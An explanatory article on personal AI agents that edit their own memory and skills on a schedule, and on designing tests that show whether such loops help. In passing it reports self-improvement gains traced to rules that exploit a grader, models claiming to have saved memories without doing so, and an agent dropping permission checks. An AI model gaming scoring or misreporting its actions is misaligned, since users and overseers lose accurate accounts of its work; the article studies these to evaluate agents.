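# Can a personal AI agent improve itself on a schedule without human review?

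## What the loop does while nobody is watching

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person over weeks or months. It answers messages, searches the web, edits files and runs commands by passing text between a large language model and ordinary software. The model retains nothing between sessions, so any information the agent needs from earlier sessions must be supplied as text. Some agents now write that text themselves. A recurring background job reads the logs of the agent's recent work and edits the files that will shape its later behaviour. Such a job is a self-update loop, and one run of it, from reading the logs to saving the edits, is a cycle.

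ChatGPT already curates memories from past chats in the background. OpenAI calls this dreaming and dates the first version to April 2025. Personal agents go further than a chatbot because they act on a user's computer and accounts, and some of them rewrite procedures as well as remembered facts. With default settings, the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent apply most of these edits before anyone has read them.

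### The parts of an agent

The language model behind an agent is called its base model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The self-update loops in personal agents usually edit files rather than change these weights.

A memory file holds text about the user, past events and lessons. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, keeps two. According to the company's *Persistent Memory*, one holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's own notes, or about 8 to 15 entries, and the other holds a user profile of up to 1,375 characters. A typical note records that a server accepts connections on port 2222 instead of the usual 22.

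A skill is a saved procedure for a kind of task, written in text and sometimes code. Nous Research's *Skills System* sets out a format that covers when to use the skill, the steps, the known pitfalls and how to confirm that the steps worked. To save space, the agent first sees only a list of names and short descriptions, and it loads a skill's full text when it needs it for a task. A bad skill therefore does harm in the tasks for which it is loaded, whereas a bad entry in Hermes Agent's memory files is present in every session.

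Standing instructions are the files that set the agent's role, manner, limits and permissions. Turing Post's *FOD#147*, a newsletter issue about OpenClaw, says that agent uses SOUL.md for identity and MEMORY.md for experience. Hermes Agent also has a SOUL.md, which Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes as the place to define the agent's default voice. But Hermes Agent also copies its memory files into the system prompt, the block of text that precedes every conversation. A memory entry such as "User prefers concise responses" therefore steers the agent much as a line in SOUL.md would, so a loop that may write only to memory can still change the agent's manner.

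All these edits are based on the trajectory, the full record of what the agent read, what it did and what it got back during one task.

### The update as a formula

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the update compactly:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

After task i, the parts of the agent that can change, θᵢ, are updated to θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), where τᵢ is the trajectory of the task and rᵢ is the feedback on it, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own critique. The agent then starts the next task with the updated parts. Shao and colleagues list four such parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the base model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the order in which the agent does things. The designer tries to choose f to maximize the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance.

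Personal agents change their memory (mem) and, through skills, their tools (T) and workflow (W). A skill that contains a script works as a tool, and one that lists steps works as part of the workflow. The model (M) does not change. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw the same boundary between the model and the scaffold, their word for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. They consider changes to the scaffold faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, and they count only durable changes as self-improvement. A line in a memory file qualifies, but a plan that the agent drafts during a task and drops at the end does not.

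In these agents, the function f is mostly the base model again, prompted to review the record. Hermes Agent by default runs the review on the same model that held the conversation, so one model makes the mistake, diagnoses it and writes the correction. The function can also change. Ren and colleagues point out that a skill may act on the agent's own configuration, for instance by tidying memory or rewriting prompts. An agent that improves such a skill also changes how it will improve itself from then on.

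The feedback r is the weak term. Researchers who test agents on benchmark tasks usually have a score for each attempt, but few people grade their assistant at the end of a chat. The loop therefore has to rely on corrections the user typed, error messages, and failed attempts followed by successful ones. OpenClaw relies partly on how often earlier searches retrieved a note, which measures how much the agent used the note, not whether it was true or helpful.

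### One cycle, from trigger to next session

Suppose a user asks Hermes Agent to copy a file to a test server. The agent tries port 22, and the connection fails. It tries two fixes, but neither works. The user then tells it that the server uses port 2222, and the copy succeeds.

A cycle needs a trigger, which may be a clock, a count of turns, a stretch of idle time or a call from another program. About every ten agent turns, Hermes Agent starts a second copy of itself in the background to run a review, with access to the memory and skill tools and read-only access to other files. When the base model runs on the user's own graphics card through Hermes Agent's built-in server, the review waits until the machine is idle, since a new request from the user would interrupt it. After half an hour in the queue, it runs anyway.

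The copy then reads the log, in this case by replaying the conversation. This costs money because every request the review makes sends the whole text back to the model. Nous Research therefore limits the total for each review, by default to three quarters of what the model can take in at once and never more than 600,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A user can also give the review to a cheaper model, which receives the recent turns in full and a summary of the older ones. Nous Research reports that in its tests the cheaper model captured identical memories and nearly identical skills at roughly a third to a fifth of the cost. The result doesn't show whether either model's notes helped afterwards.

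The agent then draws lessons from the trajectory. The port number is an easy case, since the user stated the correction and the next attempt confirmed it. The two failed repairs are harder, because one trajectory is not enough to tell whether they are useless in general or only on this server. Nous Research asks for skills that hold "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a clause giving the reason, and no dates or incident stories. This keeps the text short enough to load, but it also removes the evidence, so a rule based on one incident looks the same as a rule based on fifty.

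The review turns its lesson into a proposed edit, written as a tool call. A memory edit can add an entry, replace part of one, or remove one. Short facts such as the port go to memory, and longer procedures go to a skill. The edit may have to pass a gate, a rule that determines whether it is written to the file. In Hermes Agent, the default gate on a new memory entry is a set of mechanical checks that do not test whether the lesson is correct. The entry must fit the character limit, must not exactly duplicate an existing entry, and must not match known patterns of malicious instructions.

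If the edit passes, the software saves it to disk. But Nous Research warns that small models, below roughly 30 billion parameters, often generate a message saying they have remembered something without calling the memory tool, so the file doesn't change.

The saved note does not affect the current session. Hermes Agent copies its memory files into the system prompt when a session starts and keeps that copy unchanged until the session ends. On a messaging service such as Telegram, one session can run for weeks while the review keeps adding notes that the conversation does not include. The agent's behaviour changes only in the next session, possibly long after the incident that prompted the note, and the user has little reason to connect the two.

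From then on the agent works with its own notes in view, and the next cycle reads the resulting trajectories, so a mistaken note can help produce records that seem to confirm it. OpenClaw guards against the most direct version of this by removing recalled notes from transcripts before it looks for new memories. Nous Research warns users not to point two running agents at one memory directory, because their entries would build on each other and produce a state that neither agent nor the user wrote.

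### Three deployed designs

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has the design closest to a night shift. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a job that starts at 3 a.m. by default and runs in phases named after stages of sleep. The light phase reads recent daily notes, session transcripts and records of past searches, removes duplicates and sets candidate lines aside. The REM phase summarises recurring themes and marks the candidates connected with them, which gives those candidates a small advantage later. Only the deep phase writes to long-term memory, which is stored in MEMORY.md. It scores the candidates, discards those below fixed thresholds, and checks the rest against the daily notes they came from, in case the user has since deleted or changed the text.

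A language model without access to tools then chooses which surviving candidates to add, which to merge with existing entries and which old entries to replace. Ordinary code, not the model, assembles the new text from the sourced snippets. If the model is unavailable or its answer fails validation, the code appends lines to the end of the file instead. OpenClaw also drops every candidate with an untrusted recorded origin before it reaches the model, and leaves out sessions that no person took part in, such as scheduled jobs. These precautions limit where a memory can come from and how much one night's rewrite can change, but they don't require a person's approval. OpenClaw saves the old file first and writes a summary of the changes and a short narrative diary to DREAMS.md, which the user may not open.

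OpenClaw's documentation used to describe dreaming as opt-in and disabled by default. The current documentation lists it as enabled, so someone who installs the agent now gets the nightly job without asking for it.

Hermes Agent splits the work between two jobs. The background review can change more than the other job because it writes both memory and skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, the review may patch or rewrite any skill it learns from, including those the user wrote by hand, those bundled with the program, and those the user has pinned (pinning only blocks deletion). An edited copy of a bundled skill also stops receiving the developer's updates, because the updater treats it as locally modified. The review cannot rewrite SOUL.md with its default tools.

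Hermes Agent's approval setting is off by default, so new memory entries and all changes to skills take effect immediately. Even with the setting off, the background review needs the user's approval to change or remove an existing memory entry, so it can add a false entry more easily than it can remove one. The user normally sees a one-line notice in the chat when memory or a skill has changed.

The curator is Hermes Agent's slower job. It is on by default and runs once at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. In its default mode, it counts how often the agent has used each skill that the review created and archives the neglected ones, without using a language model. An optional mode adds a language model that merges and rewrites overlapping skills.

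Anthropic's dreaming feature runs a loop with the same structure in Managed Agents, a service on which software developers build agents for their own organisations or customers. These are not personal agents in the sense used so far. Anthropic launched the feature in May 2026 as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Dreams* still lists it as one. A dream takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and over minutes to hours produces a second store in which the model has merged duplicates, replaced outdated entries and added new insights. The developer can steer the process with general instructions, for example to concentrate on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. The original store stays unchanged, and the agents are unaffected until the developer attaches the new store to future sessions.

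Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), describes dreaming as a scheduled process and lets developers choose between automatic updates and reviewing changes first. Under the documented interface, the developer's program requests each dream, and automatic updating seems to mean that the same program attaches the result without a person reading it. The separate copy makes review convenient but does not ensure it. More can also depend on one cycle here than in a personal agent, because several agents can share a single store, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* notes.

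| Loop | What triggers it | What it may edit | Does an edit take effect without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw dreaming | A clock, at 3 a.m. each night by default | Long-term memory (MEMORY.md), plus a diary for the user | Yes |
| Hermes Agent background review | About every ten agent turns | Memory files and any skill it learns from | Yes for new memory entries and for skills; changes to or removals of existing memory entries wait for the user |
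| Hermes Agent curator | Seven days since the last run and two idle hours | Skills that the review created: archives unused ones, and merges or rewrites them only if the user turns that on | Yes |
| Anthropic dreaming | A request from the developer's program, which can follow a schedule | A new copy of the memory store | No, until the developer attaches the copy; a program can do that with no person reading it |

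None of these jobs is documented as rewriting standing instructions, so on paper the loop can change only what the agent knows and how it performs particular tasks. In Hermes Agent this limit is partial, because memory entries sit in the same system prompt as the standing instructions and can themselves contain instructions.

### Earlier systems

Programs that edit their own working rules are decades older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving heuristics, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change raised its expected future reward. Language models then made it possible to write the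 rules in plain English. Reflexion (2023) turned an agent's failures into written reflections for use in the next attempt. Generative Agents (2023) gave the characters in a simulated town a running record of their experiences, from which a model periodically drew broader conclusions. Voyager (2023) played Minecraft and stored working code in a growing library of skills. Sleep-time Compute (2025) proposed using a model's idle time to work through material before the user asks about it. OpenClaw credits Generative Agents and Sleep-time Compute as influences on dreaming.

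A nightly job on a personal agent ordinarily has neither a person to judge its edits, as EURISKO had, nor a proof that they are improvements, as the Gödel machine would have had. The developers' published results do not establish that the edits help, either. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that task completion rates at Harvey, which builds agents for legal work, rose about sixfold with dreaming in Harvey's own tests, but the announcement does not give the number of tasks or describe the agent used for comparison. The sum in the formula of Shao and colleagues has a related limitation, because it adds up how well the tasks went and has no term for how they would have gone had the files stayed the same. In the test server example, the note about port 2222 spares the user a repeated correction if the agent would otherwise have tried port 22 again. The note makes no difference if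 the agent would have found the port in a configuration file, and it does harm if the administrator has since moved the server back to port 22. The memory file is identical in all three cases, so judging a self-update loop requires comparing how the agent does with the whole set of edits to how it would have done without them.

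## Setting up a test that can show improvement

A self-update loop has improved an agent if the agent now gets better results on the user's future tasks, on average, than it would have got without the loop, at a comparable cost and without losing earlier abilities or safe behaviour. To estimate what would have happened without the loop, a tester keeps a frozen copy: the same agent, on the same base model and with the same tools, whose files stay as they were before the loop ran. If x is one of the user's future tasks and u is the score of an attempt at it, the loop's contribution is

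Δ = E[u(updated agent, x) − u(frozen copy, x)]

where E stands for the average over all such tasks.

An average can rise while something important gets worse, so a positive Δ is not enough. For example, an agent that stops asking for permission before it sends emails will finish more tasks but act less safely. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that agents adapting to new kinds of task often became worse at kinds they had already mastered. The test therefore needs separate checks for cost, earlier abilities and safe behaviour.

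This definition is stricter than the one Ren and colleagues use. Theirs would count even a loop that saved one wrong note every night as self-improvement, because the change lasts.

Suppose an agent completed 70% of its tasks in March and 78% in June, while a loop edited its files every night. In April, the developer also moved the agent to a newer base model. To measure the loop's effect, the user runs the June tasks on a frozen copy with the March files and the new model, and it completes 77%. The loop's edits account for one point of the gain, and the upgrade and any other changes between March and June account for the other seven. The frozen copy needs the new model because a copy on the old one might still have completed 70%, which would have made the loop seem responsible for all eight points.

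### What can pass for improvement

The figures that are easiest to collect about a loop, such as the size of its memory file or the number of skills on its list, show how active it is. But an agent can recall its notes perfectly and still work no better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, criticises earlier memory tests for checking whether a system can answer questions about past conversations rather than whether what it remembers helps with later work. More notes can also do harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an experiment in which a model's repeatedly consolidated notes helped at first but later made its results worse than those of an agent with no memory.

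Speed is useful if the results stay good, but an agent may get faster by memorising the steps of one task. *SEA-Eval* (2026) tests for this by giving an agent the same task several times, along with similar tasks. If the agent gets faster only on the repeated task, it has memorised steps rather than learned a method. Memorised steps may be enough for a user who files the same report every Friday.

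An agent's ratings of its own work are weaker evidence, since the same model usually writes the notes and does the rating. If a note wrongly records that the user likes short answers, the agent will write short answers and rate them highly.

Over three months, the user may also learn which requests the agent handles well and how to phrase them, so the success rate can rise even if the agent's files never change. Giving the updated and frozen copies the same requests removes this effect but can introduce another error. A user who relies on the agent's notes may start to write "send it in the usual format", which only the updated copy can follow. The frozen copy then fails tasks it would have completed with full instructions.

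Even a real lead over the frozen copy can come from a flaw in the grading. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the largest published gains from self-improving agents on twelve benchmarks. For each gain, they picked the one rule in the rewritten prompts and skills that seemed most responsible, and added only that rule to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above three points, that rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically exploited the scoring, for example by telling the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. When they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

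A personal agent that learns its user's preferred format has learned something useful, because the user has to read the answer. But if a program or another model grades the answers, the agent may have learned only what that grader rewards. The audit also suggests an extra control that is easy to add: a frozen copy of the agent with the single most useful line from the new files pasted in. If that copy does as well as the updated agent, the user could have written the line by hand without running the loop.

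### The Harvey result

Anthropic reports a sixfold rise in completion rate for Harvey's agents. The launch announcement mentions that the agents remembered "filetype workarounds and tool-specific patterns" between sessions, but it doesn't give the starting rate. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most about 17%, and the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

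Very low starting rates are common in this field. *Don't Train the Model*, an analysis of Harvey's public Legal Agent Benchmark, reports that shortly after the benchmark appeared, Claude Opus 4.7 finished 7.1% of tasks end to end, GPT-5.5 finished 2.1% and GPT-5.4 finished 0.4%. When the starting rate is this low, a few extra completions can multiply it several times. Overcoming a single obstacle could also account for much of the rise. If an agent fails most tasks because it cannot save a document in the required file type, one note with the workaround turns many failures into successes. That would be a real gain, but it would not help much in predicting what the next fifty dreams would add.

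Readers can't credit dreaming with the result without knowing what Harvey compared it with. The right comparison is an agent with the same base model, tools and ordinary memory, but with dreaming turned off. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the comparison agent had any memory between sessions. The same announcement also launched outcomes, a feature that has a separate grader check the work against a rubric and send it back for another attempt. Anthropic reports that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in its own testing. A 10-point gain would raise a 2% success rate to 12%, a sixfold increase without any dreaming. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Harvey turned on both features for this test, but a published control would rule out that explanation.

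The tasks matter as much as the comparison agent. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026) describes a separate Harvey experiment from a month earlier. A language model judged an agent's work on 12 legal tasks and wrote feedback. A coding agent used the feedback to change the first agent's tools and instructions, and the first agent then tried the same tasks again. The average score rose from 40.8% to 87.7%, and five of the tasks started with scores between 2% and 7%. Harvey warned that the experiment was small and did not generalise to all legal work. Scores on tasks the agent has already practised with feedback show how well it can correct itself on those tasks. If the dreaming test had the same design, its result would need repeating on held-out tasks that were not used in any dream.

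A reader would also want to know the number of tasks and runs, and the total cost, including the dreams. A public test is possible, since Harvey has released an open-source version of its benchmark, and Vals AI (2026) runs models on a held-out part of it and publishes the results with error bars.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the updated agent's true success rate is 75% and the frozen copy's is 70%. In a live trial, the user sends each new task to one of the two at random until each has had n tasks. The result of one task has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the gap between the two observed success rates has a variance of (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/n, or 0.3975/n. The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the observed gap from the true gap of 5 percentage points.

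A two-sided 5% test reports a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that gives a false alarm one time in twenty if the versions are equally good. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

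n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 tasks for each version

That is 2,500 tasks, or about four months for a user with 20 tasks a day. OpenClaw's nightly job would run about 125 more times during the trial, so the trial would measure the average effect of a changing set of files, not the effect of any one edit.

The required number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the difference. To confirm the loop's one-point gain in the earlier example, from 77% to 78%, the user would need about 27,000 tasks for each version and more than seven years. Large effects take far fewer tasks to confirm. Detecting a sixfold rise from 10% to 60% would take roughly ten tasks for each version, and detecting one from 2% to 12% would take about a hundred.

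Replaying the same tasks with both versions takes less data. Suppose the updated agent succeeds where the frozen copy fails on 10% of tasks, the reverse happens on 5%, and the two get the same result on the remaining 85%. Score each task as +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The average is again 0.05, and the variance is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05², or about 0.15, so

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 tasks

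The user brings that many tasks in about 24 days, and the agent attempts each one twice, once with each version. A replay needs fewer tasks than a live trial because the versions agree on 85% of them. In a live trial, one version may happen to get more of the easy tasks, but in a replay both attempt every task. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on 40% of tasks (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70), and the paired formula would give 1,250 again.

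### Obstacles to replaying old tasks

Conditions have often changed since the original task. Ren and colleagues point out that websites change their layouts and the steps a visitor has to take, so gains measured on saved pages can fade quickly on live ones. But replaying old tasks on live pages doesn't always work either, because a flight search from last month has no correct answer today. Saved pages at least give both versions the same input, but the result describes how they would have done last month.

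Tasks with side effects are harder to replay. An agent that replays "pay this invoice" on real accounts will pay it twice. The tester can replace the payment and email tools with dummies that record what the agent tried to do. But a dummy can return the original reply only if the agent repeats its original action. If the updated agent asks the supplier a better question, the log contains no answer to it. Software work suits replay better because the tester can restore the files and run the same automatic checks each time.

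Old tasks also contain other people's messages, medical letters and passwords. To replay them, the user has to keep material they might otherwise have deleted and send it through the base model again, usually on a company's servers. The loop also must not have read the test tasks, because its notes may then contain the answers. A user who wants 470 held-out tasks therefore has to withhold more than three weeks of work from the loop, which cannot learn from that work in the meantime.

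An agent's score also varies by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems without changing anything between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Most runs on the same problem diverged early, and small differences then led to different approaches. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% of them on some attempts but not others.

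Chance variation between runs reduces the advantage of pairing, because even two identical copies would get different results on many tasks. If chance raises the wins from 10% to 15% and the losses from 5% to 10%, detecting the same five-point difference takes about 780 tasks instead of 470. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces the number of tasks needed but requires more attempts.

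Repeating the test cannot remove another source of chance, the loop itself. Zeng and colleagues distinguish σ, the spread in scores when the same files are retested, from τ, the spread in true quality between files produced by separate runs of the same loop. In their experiments, σ reached 4.5 points and τ reached 12.3. Only σ affects a comparison of tonight's files with the frozen ones. Deciding whether to leave the loop unreviewed also involves τ, because the user needs to know whether the loop will keep producing good files. One agent with one history provides only a single sample of what the loop can produce.

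To compare two methods of self-improvement, Zeng and colleagues calculate the number of independent runs that each needs:

N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

In nine papers on self-improving agents, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size takes about 5 runs of each method on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Only 6 of the 171 results in those papers were averaged over more than one run of the self-improvement loop.

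Three runs per system is a common compromise, but it can be too few to show which system is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents and found that the weaker of two agent-and-model pairings came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible three-run comparisons. A small p-value from one run of each system doesn't solve the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such a test can correctly describe the two runs without establishing that the methods behind them differ.

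### A small personal test set

Few users will replay 470 tasks, but thirty are manageable. The best candidates are past tasks whose correct result is known, such as an expense total the accountant accepted, a script that ran, or a letter the user sent unchanged. For each task, the user saves the request, the files the agent needs, and a check written before either version runs. The check should be mechanical where possible, such as whether the total matches or the document opens. Where it needs judgement, the user should read the two answers without knowing which version wrote them.

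Each request should contain everything the frozen copy needs, so that the result doesn't depend on whether it understands a phrase like "the usual format". Besides routine jobs, the set should include some tasks that resemble recent work, some that are unrelated to it, and several where the agent should stop and ask. For the tasks that require asking, the user should check what the agent tried to do, because an agent that deletes the correct folder without asking has failed. The user should also record the cost of each attempt and add the cost of the loop's reviews.

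The agent must not learn from the test. Hermes Agent's background review and OpenClaw's nightly job could both learn from its transcripts, so the user has to turn off memory and skill writing during the test and store the tasks and their logs where the loop cannot read them. Even then, reusing the same thirty tasks to judge one edit after another makes the test less reliable, because it favors edits that happen to suit those tasks.

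A set of thirty tasks is good for finding damage. The user can run the frozen copy five times on each candidate task and keep mainly those it completes every time, so that a later failure stands out. If an edit breaks 10% of tasks like those in the set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the thirty will fail. If it breaks 1%, the chance is only 26%. A single failure may still be chance, because an agent that succeeds at a task nine times in ten passes five trials in a row 59% of the time. The user should therefore run the task again before blaming the edit. Losing six tasks and gaining none is stronger evidence, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would be all gains or all losses only about 3% of the time.

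Thirty tasks can expose a broken script, a wrong address that the agent now uses everywhere, a forgotten rule about asking permission, or a doubling of cost, but are too few to confirm a five-percentage-point gain, which would be one or two extra successes.

Measuring particular steps can provide more information from the same attempts. Zeng and colleagues measured whether a coding agent ran a test after editing a file and whether its checking commands let error messages through. In a preliminary analysis, the error-message measure had 13 to 57 times less noise than the final pass-or-fail result. Such measures help show what an edit to the agent changed, but not whether it helped, because an agent that checks its work more often may not complete more tasks.

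### How benchmarks measure learning over time

Researchers with more tasks and more money face the same problem, and recent benchmarks of learning agents come close to the frozen-copy comparison. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of related problems in six fields, each with a hidden regularity that an agent can discover as it works. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it makes. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date.

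For each problem t, Asawa and colleagues define the gain as gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless), where r is the reward. The stateful system can use its earlier experience, while the stateless one is the same system starting afresh. A hard problem lowers both rewards, so it does not look like a loss of learning. To compare fields, they divide the average gain by the most the stateless system could still have improved. A rise from 77% to 78% would count as 1/23, or about 4%, of the available improvement.

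All twelve systems had a positive average gain, from 6.2% to 25.4% of the available improvement, so agents can learn from experience when there is something to learn. The largest gain came from the simplest method, which keeps the whole history in the model's input and writes no notes. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 18.2% for a notepad, the method closest to a personal agent's memory file. The ranking is uncertain, because Mem0, an automatic memory system, matched the plain history when both used GPT-5.4 (20.2% and 20.1%, with wide margins of error). Still, the result suggests comparing any self-update loop with a second baseline, an agent that can simply reread its recent logs.

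The stateless control starts every problem with nothing, while a frozen copy of a personal agent would keep the notes and instructions it had before the loop ran. A user who has already written a good instruction file should therefore expect a smaller improvement from the loop than the one measured in a benchmark that starts with an empty file.

Other recent papers use a memoryless control in different ways. *EvoDisco* (2026) scores agents while they learn and again on held-out tasks with all memory writing disabled, which separates lasting knowledge from adjustment during the run. Self-RAG, one of the methods it compares, did worse than the agent without memory in four of eight such measurements, and those losses could not have been detected without that control. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) subtracts the mean of five memoryless runs from every method's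 score. This requires few control runs, but if those five happened to score low, every method looks better than it is. *Hippo* (2026) averages eight attempts at each task and repeats the whole experiment three times. One of its memoryless agents may take 50 steps per attempt where the others get 30, which helps show whether memory improves results more than extra steps would.

Some scores over a sequence of tasks don't separate learning from existing ability. In the main setting of *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. A strong model could pass several levels without learning anything, so the level it reaches has to be compared with the same agent's result without its accumulated experience.

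The order of tasks also affects results. *Evo-Memory* (2025) ran agents through tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Most methods' results varied considerably with the order, though its own method, ReMem, held up in both. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested two memory-based methods on shuffled tasks and found a loss of 4.5% instead of the expected gain of 1.5%. A user's tasks arrive in no set order, so a gain that depends on a helpful sequence may not appear in everyday use.

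Benchmarks can also supply information that a nightly job lacks. In *Hippo*'s web experiments, two of the competing memory methods received the official outcomes and reference answers while building their memories. A personal agent reviewing yesterday's logs usually has neither, so it must first work out which tasks went wrong.

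## Working out from its own logs what went wrong

To learn from a day's work, an agent has to decide which results were good and what caused the bad ones. If it gets either wrong, it can save a false lesson. In an ordinary week, its evidence comes from program output, later events, the user's corrections and the model's own opinion.

### One week of evidence

Suppose the agent writes a script to add up the user's travel expenses, and the script stops with an error because one receipt is in Swiss francs. Program output like this is immediate and doesn't depend on the base model's judgment of its own work, but it reveals only the errors the program checks for. If the script had added the francs to the euros without converting them, it would have run without an error and printed a wrong total.

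If the agent emails an invoice on Tuesday and the message bounces on Wednesday, the bounce is good evidence that Tuesday's task failed. The loop still has to connect the bounce to that task, because Tuesday's log ends with a sent message and that night's cycle probably counted the task as a success.

On Thursday the user writes that dentist appointments belong in the calendar she shares with her husband. No program could have detected the agent's mistake, since nobody had written the rule down. But users correct only the mistakes they notice, and they sometimes approve work that is wrong.

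The agent books a hotel after looking at one website. The booking goes through, and the user thanks it. That night the model reviews the conversation and rates the task a success. The model can rate every task this way, but this rating is wrong because the hotel's own site offered the same room for €60 less. The log looks the same as the log of a good booking, so no reviewer could find the failure without searching for the room again.

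*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can fail silently and end with wrong or unsafe output. Agents also disregard warnings that do appear in the log. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorted reasoning failures on database tasks by type. In the baseline runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro treated its output as adequate despite evidence to the contrary in 24.2% of its failures. GPT 5.4 Pro did so in 1.0% of its failures, but 75.8% of them came from wrong beliefs, which the GPT models tended to apply consistently. An agent that applies a wrong belief consistently may leave a log with no contradictions for a review to find.

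### Can a closed loop add knowledge?

Suppose a loop had no evidence except the model's opinion. A simple argument sets a limit on what it could achieve:

1. The loop reads only the base model's weights and text that the model produced from them.
2. No calculation can put more information about the world into its output than its inputs contained.
3. The loop's notes therefore contain no facts about the world that the model lacked.
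4. A model doesn't always use what it has. It may answer the same question correctly in six attempts out of ten.
5. The loop can therefore make the model use its existing knowledge more consistently, and can do nothing else.

The claim about calculations is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model with its existing files, and N the new notes. If N depends on W only through M, then

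I(W; N) ≤ I(W; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The randomness in a model's output doesn't help, because it has no connection with W.

Taking a majority vote over a model's own answers can make it much more accurate without any new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-3.5 answer 1,319 grade-school maths problems. It got 76.7% right with one attempt at each, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine attempts. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of process sharpening, which shifts a model towards the responses it is most confident in. Sharpening helps when those responses also tend to be better. If the model gives the right answer in three attempts out of ten and the same wrong answer in the other seven, a majority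 vote will be wrong nearly every time.

A personal agent's logs do contain facts from the world. For example, the model could not have known that the test server uses port 2222 until the user typed it. The argument therefore does not apply to a personal agent's loop as a whole, but it still applies to individual tasks. The log of the hotel booking, for instance, contains nothing about the cheaper room. Even when a log does record an outside fact, it may not show the cause. The bounced invoice shows that the address failed, but not whether the client had moved or the agent had mistyped it. If nothing else in the log settles the question, the loop has to rely on the model's opinion.

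Another reply to the argument is that some tasks are easier to check than to do. The rules and starting numbers of a sudoku already determine its solution, so the solution adds no information in the technical sense, but it is still useful to anyone who wants the puzzle solved. A model that tries many grids and checks them against the rules can save a solution that it would rarely reach in one attempt. This does more than make its answers consistent, since the correct grid may be its least frequent answer. The argument's conclusion therefore holds for facts that the model lacks, but not for consequences that it could work out and check.

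### The gap between generating and verifying

How much a model gains by checking its own answers is measurable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average true score of the generator's answers. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The gap is how much this filtering raises the average true score. Suppose six of ten answers are right, and the verifier keeps five right answers and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, a gap of 23 points. A verifier that keeps answers at random has an expected gap of zero.

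Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from open-weight models of several sizes and had the model check each answer once. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers using these checks raised this to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. On trivia questions, the gain from filtering stayed below one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it. In a personal agent's work, checking whether the expenses add up is like checking the sudoku, and checking whether a client still uses an old email address is like checking the trivia.

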